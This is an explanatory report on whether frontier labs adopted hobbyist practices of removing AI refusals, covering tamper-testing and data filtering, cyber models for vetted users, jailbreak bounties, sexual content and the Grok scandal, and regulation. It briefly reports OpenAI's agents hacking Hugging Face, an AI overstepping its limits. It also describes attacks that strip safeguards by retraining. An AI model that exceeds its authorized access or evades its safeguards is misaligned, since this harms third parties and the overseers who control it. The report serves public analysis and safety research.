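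According to OpenAI's model card, three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the testing organization METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft, unpublished details and a one-hour question session. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. The changes included a new test based on laboratory procedures that aren't available online. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High.

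Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated the competing open-weight models, which they did not retrain, and that most of the tests used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. They also warn about judging each release against the last, a mistake NASA's reviewers made with the O-rings. If every developer shows that its new model is only slightly more capable than those already available, the small increases can still add up to a dangerous level of capability.

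The paper cites several publicly released uncensored models, including one from a small Hugging Face account, as evidence that people would remove gpt-oss's refusals. It also cites academic studies that had shown since 2023 that refusals could be removed. For the test itself, the researchers used OpenAI's own training system instead of a hobbyist's method. The hobbyists' models helped show that the threat was real, but the academic work could have prompted the same test.

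Labs also pay outsiders to attack their closed models. Users had traded jailbreaks on Reddit since ChatGPT's first weeks. In February 2025 Anthropic put new filters around a Claude model and invited the public to get past them on eight questions about chemical weapons. In about a week 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them got past the filters on all eight questions, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. OpenAI later offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers. Software companies had paid for reports of security flaws since the 1990s, so the labs didn't need to get the idea of paying outsiders from hobbyists. But the contests used the same skills as hobbyist jailbreaking, and the labs adopted it as a test without accepting it as a normal way to use their models.

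### Leaving the knowledge out

A different approach is to limit how much dangerous knowledge a model learns in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on unfiltered data and on versions of the same data with text about risky biology removed.

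The filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped all of these documents, which made up 8.42 per cent of the main training set. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

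The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged possible answers one at a time, and they showed no overall loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models remained resistant after 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards, added after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the best of those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

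The filter could not stop a model from using information in its prompt, so the filtered models answered well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. A second safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so an attacker could continue it for longer without much computing power.

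The tests measured factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Multiple-choice scores can also be misleading. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 per cent on the original version of the main test, which had four options per question, so O'Brien and colleagues used stricter subsets of the questions.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, possibly because a model can learn a fact from the half that remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how developers do it, and that model cards often leave out the details needed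 to compare results.

Filtering training data also doesn't prevent many uses of uncensored models. A model trained on filtered biology data could still write a convincing scam message once somebody had removed its refusals. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well against general behaviors such as toxicity. Nobody knows how well it would work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

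Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems. Developers still lack safeguards against retraining that keep working when other researchers attack them, an agreed way to test for tampering, and a practical way to evaluate the thousands of altered models on sites such as Hugging Face. They also cannot reliably trace which model an altered copy came from, particularly if someone has merged several models.

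The review checked the documentation of popular models from ten organizations. Six reported something about choosing training data for safety, but only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what would happen if somebody tampered with the model. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists testing for deliberate retraining before release as a priority, and calls careful filtering of training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove. A year after gpt-oss, there was little sign that other developers had adopted OpenAI's test.

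### R1 1776 and models for governments

While some researchers were trying to keep refusals in place, companies had begun to remove certain kinds. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released the weights of R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored by the Chinese government, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek's original model avoided these subjects.

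Perplexity called R1 1776 "uncensored", the hobbyists' word, but wanted to remove one government's political restrictions rather than every refusal, a narrower aim than most hobbyists had. Microsoft made the distinction clearer in April 2025 with its own version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered the blocked political questions but had additional safety training. Wallace and colleagues still cite R1 1776 among the uncensored models that showed what might happen to gpt-oss. Perplexity isn't a frontier lab in this report's sense, so its release is better evidence that the practice had become respectable in business than that it had reached the most regulated companies.

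In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies, and said that they refuse less when handling classified material. An ordinary model may refuse to discuss a secret document, which makes it useless to an analyst whose job is to read such documents. Only people working in classified environments can use Claude Gov, whereas anyone can download an uncensored model.

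### Cyber models for vetted users

Refusals are a particular problem in security work because attack and defence start with many of the same steps. Someone who asks a model to find weaknesses in a program may want to repair it or break into it. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of legitimate work. It began a pilot to check users' identities and give those it trusted more freedom.

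Two months later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with a lower "refusal boundary" for security work. The model could also help users examine a compiled program for malicious code without the source code. OpenAI gave it first to selected security companies, organizations and researchers. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*, the company also gave the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so that they could evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

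GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Of all these products, it most resembles what hobbyists make, since it is nearly the same model with fewer refusals. But the programme's safeguards still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malicious software and attacking other people's systems.

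In August OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for advanced research and simulated attacks, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red customers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that this model responded to 95 per cent of a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, compared with 2 per cent for the version for Blue customers and 1.5 per cent for the ordinary model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

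The fourth model of the year, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that researchers used it to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox. They also built working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. OpenAI trained the model to be more skilled as well as to refuse less, so the results don't show how much refusing less contributed.

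### Who could use them at the end of 2026

The table shows how OpenAI's help page described access at the end of November 2026.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard, unless the organization also has Red | Fewer refusals |
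| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-5.5-Cyber was still available to customers who already had it, but OpenAI planned to remove it from its programming interface on 1 February 2027.

Adults can apply for Blue as individuals, while Red is open only to organizations, with a few exceptions. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out the process for a company:

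1. The company fills in a form, and an outside firm, Persona, verifies the business.
2. OpenAI checks whether the company is eligible and suitable, and decides which tier it can have.
3. An administrator turns on access for particular employees or projects, because approval alone changes nothing.
4. For Red, the company must also make its staff sign in through a central login system. GPT-6 Cyber normally accepts programmed requests only from approved internet addresses.

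Individual members have needed hardware security keys since 1 September, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. The keys make it harder for a criminal to get in with a stolen password. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they can't resell access or build it into a product for others. Some requests are still refused, even in Red.

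OpenAI learns more from these checks about the customer than about what the model will do. Axios reports that when GPT-5.6-Cyber came out, the company was still investigating how its own agents had hacked Hugging Face. A well-intentioned, verified customer's agent could still go further than it should. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training that model to stay within the limits a researcher sets, which addresses this risk in a way that identity checks cannot.

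Other labs have similar programmes. Shao reports that Anthropic's Glasswing gives vetted users capabilities its public models might block, and that Google's Fairwind offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

### OpenAI's rules for everyone else

OpenAI has also changed what its ordinary models should refuse. The rules are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom" and treated no idea as inherently off limits for discussion, provided the model didn't cause significant harm. The strictest category, for content that no context could justify, contained only sexual content involving minors. Models still had to withhold detailed instructions for building weapons, and they could write erotica or extreme gore only in suitable contexts such as fiction. OpenAI later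 reconsidered that last limit when it planned an adult mode for ChatGPT.

In August 2025 OpenAI changed its training in a similar direction with GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to judge whether a request was acceptable and then answer or refuse. GPT-5 learned to give the most useful answer it safely could, an approach OpenAI calls "safe completion". For example, if someone asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, a model can name them and explain why without describing how to produce as much gas as possible. In December 2025, however, the company added stricter guidance for users under 18.

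OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the other four are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI still sets firm boundaries, within which models should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want and use judgement when the instructions don't cover a situation. This may make it harder to predict from the document whether a model will refuse a borderline request.

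The changes answer some of the complaints about refusals from Hartford and the members of r/LocalLLaMA, but many other people had complained too, and OpenAI had enough reasons to loosen its rules apart from the hobbyists' complaints. Researchers published XSTest in 2023 to measure needless refusals, such as a model declining to explain how to "kill" a computer process. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it advertised that the new models refused unnecessarily less often than its earlier ones. American conservatives were also accusing AI companies of political censorship.

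### Did the less restrictive models come from hobbyists?

Hobbyists released uncensored models to the public about three years before OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber. Labs had less restrictive models even earlier, but kept them private. In April 2022 Anthropic researchers described versions of their models that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. Outside testers tried an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI had added its safety measures. OpenAI had also made "helpful-only" versions of other recent models, including ChatGPT agent, according to the gpt-oss model card. Labs need such models for their own safety tests because they can't measure a model's dangerous capabilities if it refuses every dangerous question.

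OpenAI did not credit a hobbyist or an uncensored model in any of its announcements of its cyber models. In the February post, it wrote that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available, and gave this as a reason to get its own models to defenders first. Open-weight competition may therefore have affected the timing, but this doesn't show that OpenAI copied anyone's method. Security professionals also had their own reasons to ask for fewer refusals.

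It is unclear whether the practice moved from hobbyists to the labs. The labs already knew how to make a model that refuses less, and paying customers wanted one. Hobbyists may have made the idea more familiar, but no known document shows that they influenced the labs' decision to sell such a model.

### Filtering or normalizing?

Whatever its origin, OpenAI's version of the practice is tightly restricted. Unlike someone who downloads an uncensored model, a Daybreak customer has to prove who they are, can lose access, and never receives the weights. The limits have also become stricter as the models have improved. In May 2026, approved defenders could get fewer refusals from OpenAI's best general model, GPT-5.5. By November, Blue approval no longer reduced refusals from GPT-6.2 Astra. If OpenAI were simply getting used to the risk, its limits would probably have loosened.

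Even so, the labs are arguably normalizing models with fewer refusals. In 2025 OpenAI kept its altered versions of gpt-oss private and used them to estimate worst-case harm. A year later it was selling GPT-5.6-Cyber, which answered nearly all of the advanced hacking requests that its standard model declined. GPT-5.6-Cyber had also reached the "High" level for cybersecurity, while gpt-oss had stayed below it even after OpenAI trained it to be dangerous. Within about ten weeks, the programme grew from a pilot to a plan for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and OpenAI expects to broaden access as its checks improve. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to continue. Shao cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that spending on AI cybersecurity would nearly double in 2026, to $51.3 billion.

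Filtering describes the cyber models better so far. OpenAI justifies wider access by citing identity checks, monitoring and limits on use, not only a period without accidents. But it hasn't published enough about how often approved customers misuse the models for outsiders to judge whether those controls work. The Model Spec is a clearer case of normalizing, because it changed the default for everyone. Models now routinely discuss controversial subjects they might once have avoided, and for most of those subjects the earlier caution probably prevented little harm.

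## Erotica, undressing images and the regulators' response, 2021–2026

In April 2021, OpenAI's limits on sexual content set off a revolt among users of AI Dungeon, the text adventure whose players had got GPT-3 to show its working the summer before. Some players were using the game to produce stories about the sexual exploitation of children, and accounts differ on who noticed. Latitude, the Utah start-up that makes the game, says on AI Dungeon's help page *OpenAI and Filters* that it became aware of the stories and took the matter to OpenAI. *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (Simonite, 2021) reports OpenAI as saying that its own new monitoring system found the stories and that it told Latitude to act.

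### AI Dungeon's filter

OpenAI, then Latitude's only supplier of language models, changed its content policy to forbid the stories. Latitude agreed with the change, and OpenAI told the company to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's. OpenAI's filter also blocked topics common in adventure games, such as sex and fantasy violence, so Latitude built its own.

Latitude began testing the filter on 26 April without telling players, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records complaints from some players that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. The software banned some players by mistake, and Latitude's moderators read private stories to comply with OpenAI's policy.

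The game itself wrote some of the offending text and could then ban the player for it. Members of the community found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to fine-tune the game's model. Latitude removed the material and trained a new model, and later concluded that OpenAI's underlying model also contained unsafe data. This account comes from Latitude, which puts part of the blame on OpenAI, its former supplier, but admits that it should have screened its own data.

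In August 2021 Latitude stopped reading players' stories and made a new arrangement with OpenAI. If a request tripped OpenAI's filter, the game would send it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021). Latitude still prohibited sexual content involving children, but stories could include sex between adults, generated by Latitude's models rather than OpenAI's.

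Some players had already left. In June 2021 a group of them launched NovelAI, a subscription writing service that ran fine-tuned versions of EleutherAI's open-weight models and encrypted its customers' stories. Other hobbyists worked on KoboldAI, a free program for running similar models at home. These projects are good evidence that the filter drove people towards open models, but nobody published how many players moved. Latitude mentioned broken trust in its apology but gave no figure for lost customers.

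Later services are weaker evidence of an exodus, because they drew on a much larger public that had discovered chatbots through ChatGPT. One of them, Chub, let users role-play with uncensored characters, and Fortune found a community there that seemed to relish child sexual abuse scenarios. Chub's founder said he was "disappointed, but unsurprised". The same kind of material had prompted OpenAI's rule in 2021, but OpenAI did not supply Chub and could not cut it off.

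### From open image models to undressing services

Written erotica usually involves invented people, but a user can make a sexual image from a photograph of someone who never agreed to it.

Software for undressing people in photographs is older than the popular open-weight image models. In June 2019 an anonymous developer released DeepNude, which turned a picture of a clothed woman into a fake nude. It adapted a method that university researchers had published for converting one kind of image into another. The developer withdrew the program within days of the first press coverage, but copies kept circulating.

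Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in August 2022. Hobbyists began fine-tuning it to produce images in a certain style or of a certain person. A custom version can be a small file of adjustments that other people load on top of the shared base model, so it costs little to make, store or share.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found almost 35,000 versions of image models made to depict real people, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai. People had downloaded them just under 15 million times since November 2022, or about 430 times each on average. The researchers examined more than 2,000 in detail, built on Stable Diffusion or the newer Flux, and found that 96 per cent of those targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users without large followings.

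The count doesn't directly measure how many images people made. It may also include models that aren't sexual, although the descriptions and tags showed that many were meant for sexual images. The researchers think they found only a fraction of what exists. Civitai's terms of service already prohibited non-consensual intimate images, but enforcement was poor. In May 2025 the site banned all models of real people after payment companies pressured it.

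Users of an undressing service don't have to choose or install a model. They upload a photograph, and the service redraws it with an invented body in place of the clothes. Operators seldom disclose which model they use, so no one knows what share of these services uses open-weight models. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found at least two large sites that sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family.

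General-purpose image editors can also undress people. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven of the top nine undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3 per cent of the tools it audited had any moderation (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. The seven-in-nine result covers only popular tools, so it isn't a rate for the whole site, but these are the tools most people will find.

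### Grok's "spicy" mode and the winter of 2025–26

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was more permissive than its main rivals. In August 2025 it launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that allowed some nudity. A reporter for The Verge tried the setting on Taylor Swift and got a topless video without having asked for one, although xAI's own rules forbade pornographic depictions of real people.

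Grok also has an account on X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to put them in a bikini or take off their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly, often in the same thread as the original picture. Some of the people in the photographs were children, and some images showed them in sexual positions or suffering physical harm, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Unlike undressing sites, which users have to seek out, X had the tool, the photographs and an audience in one place.

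Estimates of the volume depend on the period and on what counts as sexual:

- AI Forensics collected about 20,000 images that Grok had made between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing in 53 per cent of them. About 2 per cent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.
- The New York Times counted 4.4 million images that Grok posted over nine days. It estimated conservatively that 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, sexualized women.
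- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. It classed 65 per cent as sexualized, which implies about three million, and estimated that 23,000 of those showed children.

Vergnolle writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which overstates the precision of the last estimate. The group found 101 such images in its sample and scaled up. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The group also counted people in swimwear as sexualized and did not examine the requests, so the three million images include some that involved no real person or were made with consent. Even so, on any of these estimates, a mainstream product was making sexualized images at a rate of hundreds of thousands a day.

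xAI restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January X limited image requests to the Grok account to paying subscribers, but non-subscribers could still use the separate Grok app. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers or anyone else. It also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal.

Reuters tested the new rules with nine reporters, who uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the subjects did not consent. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. With so few requests, the drop from 82 to 67 per cent is too small to show that much had changed. Rival chatbots refused the same requests. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualized images at the earlier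 volume, so the restrictions seem to have worked much better in public than in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported on an investigation that still found explicit AI-generated content on the platform, though hosting old images is a different failure from making new ones.

According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, the team responsible for preventing Grok's worst harms had two or three people for most of 2025. She argues that xAI removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Plaintiffs have also accused the company of training on child sexual abuse material, an allegation that a court would have to test.

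### Did Grok get this from open models?

In August 2024 xAI announced that Grok would generate pictures with Flux, a model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs, whose founders had helped to create the open image model Stable Diffusion. Flux was also one of the base models for the custom models examined in *Deepfakes on Demand*. For a few months, therefore, a frontier lab's product and thousands of hobbyists' deepfake models ran on closely related technology.

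But xAI replaced Flux with its own image model, Aurora, in December 2024, a year before the scandal. Black Forest Labs is also a venture-funded company, not a group of hobbyists, and it supplied general-purpose image generation. No known document shows xAI taking an undressing method from a custom model or a website. xAI didn't need one, because a model that can edit clothing in a photograph can usually remove it unless the developer prevents that. The lack of adequate safeguards explains Grok's behaviour as well as borrowing would.

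Undressing images had been public for more than six years before Grok began producing them on X. The dates are consistent with the practice spreading from small operators to xAI, but it is unclear whether it did. The change in standards is easier to see. Mainstream labs treated sexual images of real people as a failure, whereas xAI gave sexual output its own setting and then let a public account undress strangers in images. For a few weeks, xAI went a long way towards normalizing the practice, and it began filtering these images only when regulators and governments intervened.

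### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI approached sexual content more slowly and dealt only with text. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that he was proud the company had resisted adding a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT, which might have increased growth or revenue. Two months later he announced that OpenAI would offer erotica to verified adults from December. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he answered critics by comparing the plan to film ratings and saying that OpenAI would still forbid content that harmed others. Members of r/LocalLLaMA had for years made the same complaint as Altman about "paternalistic" restrictions.

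The investor Mark Cuban doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out. He also thought nobody yet knew how addictive such chats might be, or whether they could harm young adults.

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it delayed the mode again. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personalization, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Later that month OpenAI put the mode on hold indefinitely. It told the Financial Times that it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. TechSpot adds that the company was refocusing on other products and had scrapped its video generator Sora less than a week earlier.

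The Financial Times' sources described more trouble than that, as summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026):

- Engineers found it hard to get explicit material reliably from models trained to avoid it. When they used sexual training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out.
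- The system that guessed users' ages was wrong about 10 per cent of the time.
- Advisers warned of unhealthy attachments, and one feared a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI was already facing at least eight lawsuits over deaths that families linked to ChatGPT.
- Some employees could not see how the feature served the company's mission.
- Some investors thought the possible gain was too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation.

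These reasons are compatible with OpenAI's own. Research on emotional attachment is a reasonable response to what the advisers said, and a company that wants to concentrate on other products will drop the troublesome ones first. But OpenAI's statements don't mention the technical failures or the investors, and the reports rely on unnamed sources. The 10 per cent error rate also can't be judged from one overall figure, because it combines adults mistaken for children, which is an annoyance, with children mistaken for adults, which defeats the purpose of the check.

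Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the mode, and OpenAI later dismissed her. The company says the dismissal concerned a sex discrimination case against her, not her opposition. She denies the allegation.

The engineers' difficulty shows how OpenAI's task differed from the hobbyists'. Someone making an uncensored model wants it to stop refusing and can accept whatever it then writes. OpenAI wanted a model that would write one kind of sexual scene, only for one group of customers, and reliably decline another kind. Hobbyists had not solved that problem, so OpenAI had no method to take from them.

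The decision still stood in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode had no launch date and that existing limits on erotic content remained. Hobbyists and small companies had offered uncensored erotica years before Altman's announcement, but no known document connects their work to his plan. Customer demand and competition from Grok are enough to explain the plan. OpenAI first proposed to filter the practice by allowing it only for verified adults, then blocked the expansion altogether.

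OpenAI's staff and advisers objected before there was a product, so the harm to the company was mostly embarrassment and some wasted engineering. xAI learned what its tool would do from complaints by women, children's families and others after Grok had published the pictures.

### What regulators did about Grok

Governments acted within days, at least by opening cases. The table gives the main steps in 2026.

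| Date | Authority | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Asked X for an explanation |
| 10–16 January | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| 14–16 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, then ordered xAI to stop |
| 21 January–1 February | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines | Restored access |
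| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation of X |
| 3 February | UK Information Commissioner's Office | Opened an investigation of X and xAI over personal data |
| 17 February | Ofcom | Announced an audit of how X and Grok behaved |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Narrowed its case |

The blocks were the fastest and shortest-lived measure. All three countries restored access after the company gave assurances, Indonesia conditionally. The blocks put immediate pressure on xAI, but many other demands came at the same time, so the 14 January restrictions cannot be credited to any one of them.

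Ofcom (2026) welcomed those restrictions but kept its investigation open. Its powers here come from the Online Safety Act, which covers services where users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search the web and cannot make pornography falls outside the Act. Ofcom concluded in February that it could investigate the spread of Grok's images on X, but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. It could still ask whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography. The same picture could therefore come under different rules depending on whether Grok made it in an app or in a reply on X.

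In February and March, Ofcom's researchers were to test X and Grok using accounts and devices that the regulator controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. By October, Ofcom had found a separate fault that let some accounts see age-restricted pornography without proving their age. X fixed it. Ofcom then dropped the child-protection duties from the case for the time being, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had not yet decided whether it had grounds for even a provisional finding against X. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

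The European Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is part of X's service or a closely related system. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could keep a dangerous feature out of its risk report by calling it a separate product.

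Several US states acted, most prominently California, which relied on existing law. French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February, and by March they suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise the company's value. Private companies also had leverage. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper that maps the technologies behind AI-made intimate images, cites a news report that Apple threatened to remove Grok from its App Store.

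Eleven months after the scandal, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had reached a decision on it. Some of the delay is deliberate because both must let X respond to their evidence, and a rushed decision might not survive an appeal. But X's users got most of whatever protection they have from changes xAI itself made in January.

### Laws on making and sharing the images

The US Take It Down Act became law in May 2025, before the Grok scandal. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of a person without consent, including one made with AI. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required websites of any size that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does little to stop people from making these images. A service that makes a fake nude and shows it only to the customer may fall outside both rules, because it may not be publishing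 the image or hosting users' content. By the time a victim can request removal, other people have already seen the image.

Britain also punishes the person who makes the image. Sharing an intimate image of someone without consent, whether real or AI-generated, was already an offence, as was threatening to share one. Creating or requesting one became an offence on 6 February 2026. Possessing a sexual image of a child is illegal however it was made. These offences apply whether a person uses Grok, a website or a model at home, though the police are much less likely to discover home use. Platforms also have duties, and in September Ofcom warned them that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against intimate images and deepfakes.

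The EU banned the undressing tools themselves. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained nothing on undressing. Spain proposed a ban, and the Council of the EU and the European Parliament had adopted versions of it by spring 2026. In comments collected by the Council of the European Union (2026), Belgium supported the aim but did not want the ban to delay the rest of what was meant to be a simplification bill. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

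The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets different rules for companies that supply a system and people who use it. A supplier may not offer a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also may not offer a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result. Users break the rule only if they set out to make such material. The ban on adult images applies to realistic depictions, so it excludes cartoons and invented people. A service can still operate if the person shown has given explicit consent.

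Grok as it worked in early January 2026 would be hard to defend under the rule on general systems, because users had publicly reproduced the result many thousands of times. Open-weight models are harder cases because their developers cannot watch what people do with them. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written while the text was under negotiation, warned that a ban might reach too far into open-source AI. The final text makes some allowance for this. One factor is whether people can get around the safeguards without significant technical changes, and what a developer must do afterwards depends partly on how it released the system.

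### Whether the laws reach small services

Legally, the EU ban applies to a one-person website as well as to xAI. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban is easier to enforce against the large labs because they have offices, lawyers and revenue to lose. Google and OpenAI also blocked requests for undressing images before the ban. The owners of undressing sites can hide their identities and move the sites to new addresses.

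On the day the ban took effect, Mantzarlis and a colleague found nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites still available in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Most relied on checkboxes or warnings asking users to confirm they had consent. The reporters tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated image, to avoid abusing a real person. None rejected the image because of its content, eight started to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

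One day is too soon to judge enforcement. The test also has an unavoidable weakness, because it used an artificial image and the ban protects only real people. A site might have recognized the image as artificial and treated a real woman's photograph differently. The sites probably had no such check, but the test can't prove that.

Earlier cases show that authorities can act against small operators they can identify. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of 16 undressing sites in August 2024, and about ten had closed or become unavailable in California by summer 2025. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the company behind one undressing site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages. The fine did not settle whether the site could keep offering undressing images to adults.

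Regulators can also put pressure on the larger companies that small services depend on. On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps from spreading. Mantzarlis found that the websites still used services from Cloudflare and Google, and that Meta was running advertisements for the platform behind one of them. Losing these services would make a site harder to find and more expensive to run, but it would not stop anyone from running a model on their own computer.

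To find out whether a site really checks for consent, an investigator would need to see how it processes photographs or test it with a real person's picture. Mantzarlis proposes a legal safe harbour for such tests, using images people have donated for the purpose.

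## Coding agents that act without asking, 2025–2026

For about a year and a half after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showed users a permission prompt before it changed a file or ran a command. Users could turn the prompts off with a flag that Anthropic named `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. They called this "YOLO mode", from "you only live once", and many of them normally worked this way.

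Users made a habit of leaving on the option that lets coding agents act without approval, but hobbyists didn't invent it. Command-line programs have let users skip confirmations for decades. Auto-GPT's continuous mode removed a similar approval step in 2023, but no known document connects it to the option in coding agents.

### Why users stop reading the prompts

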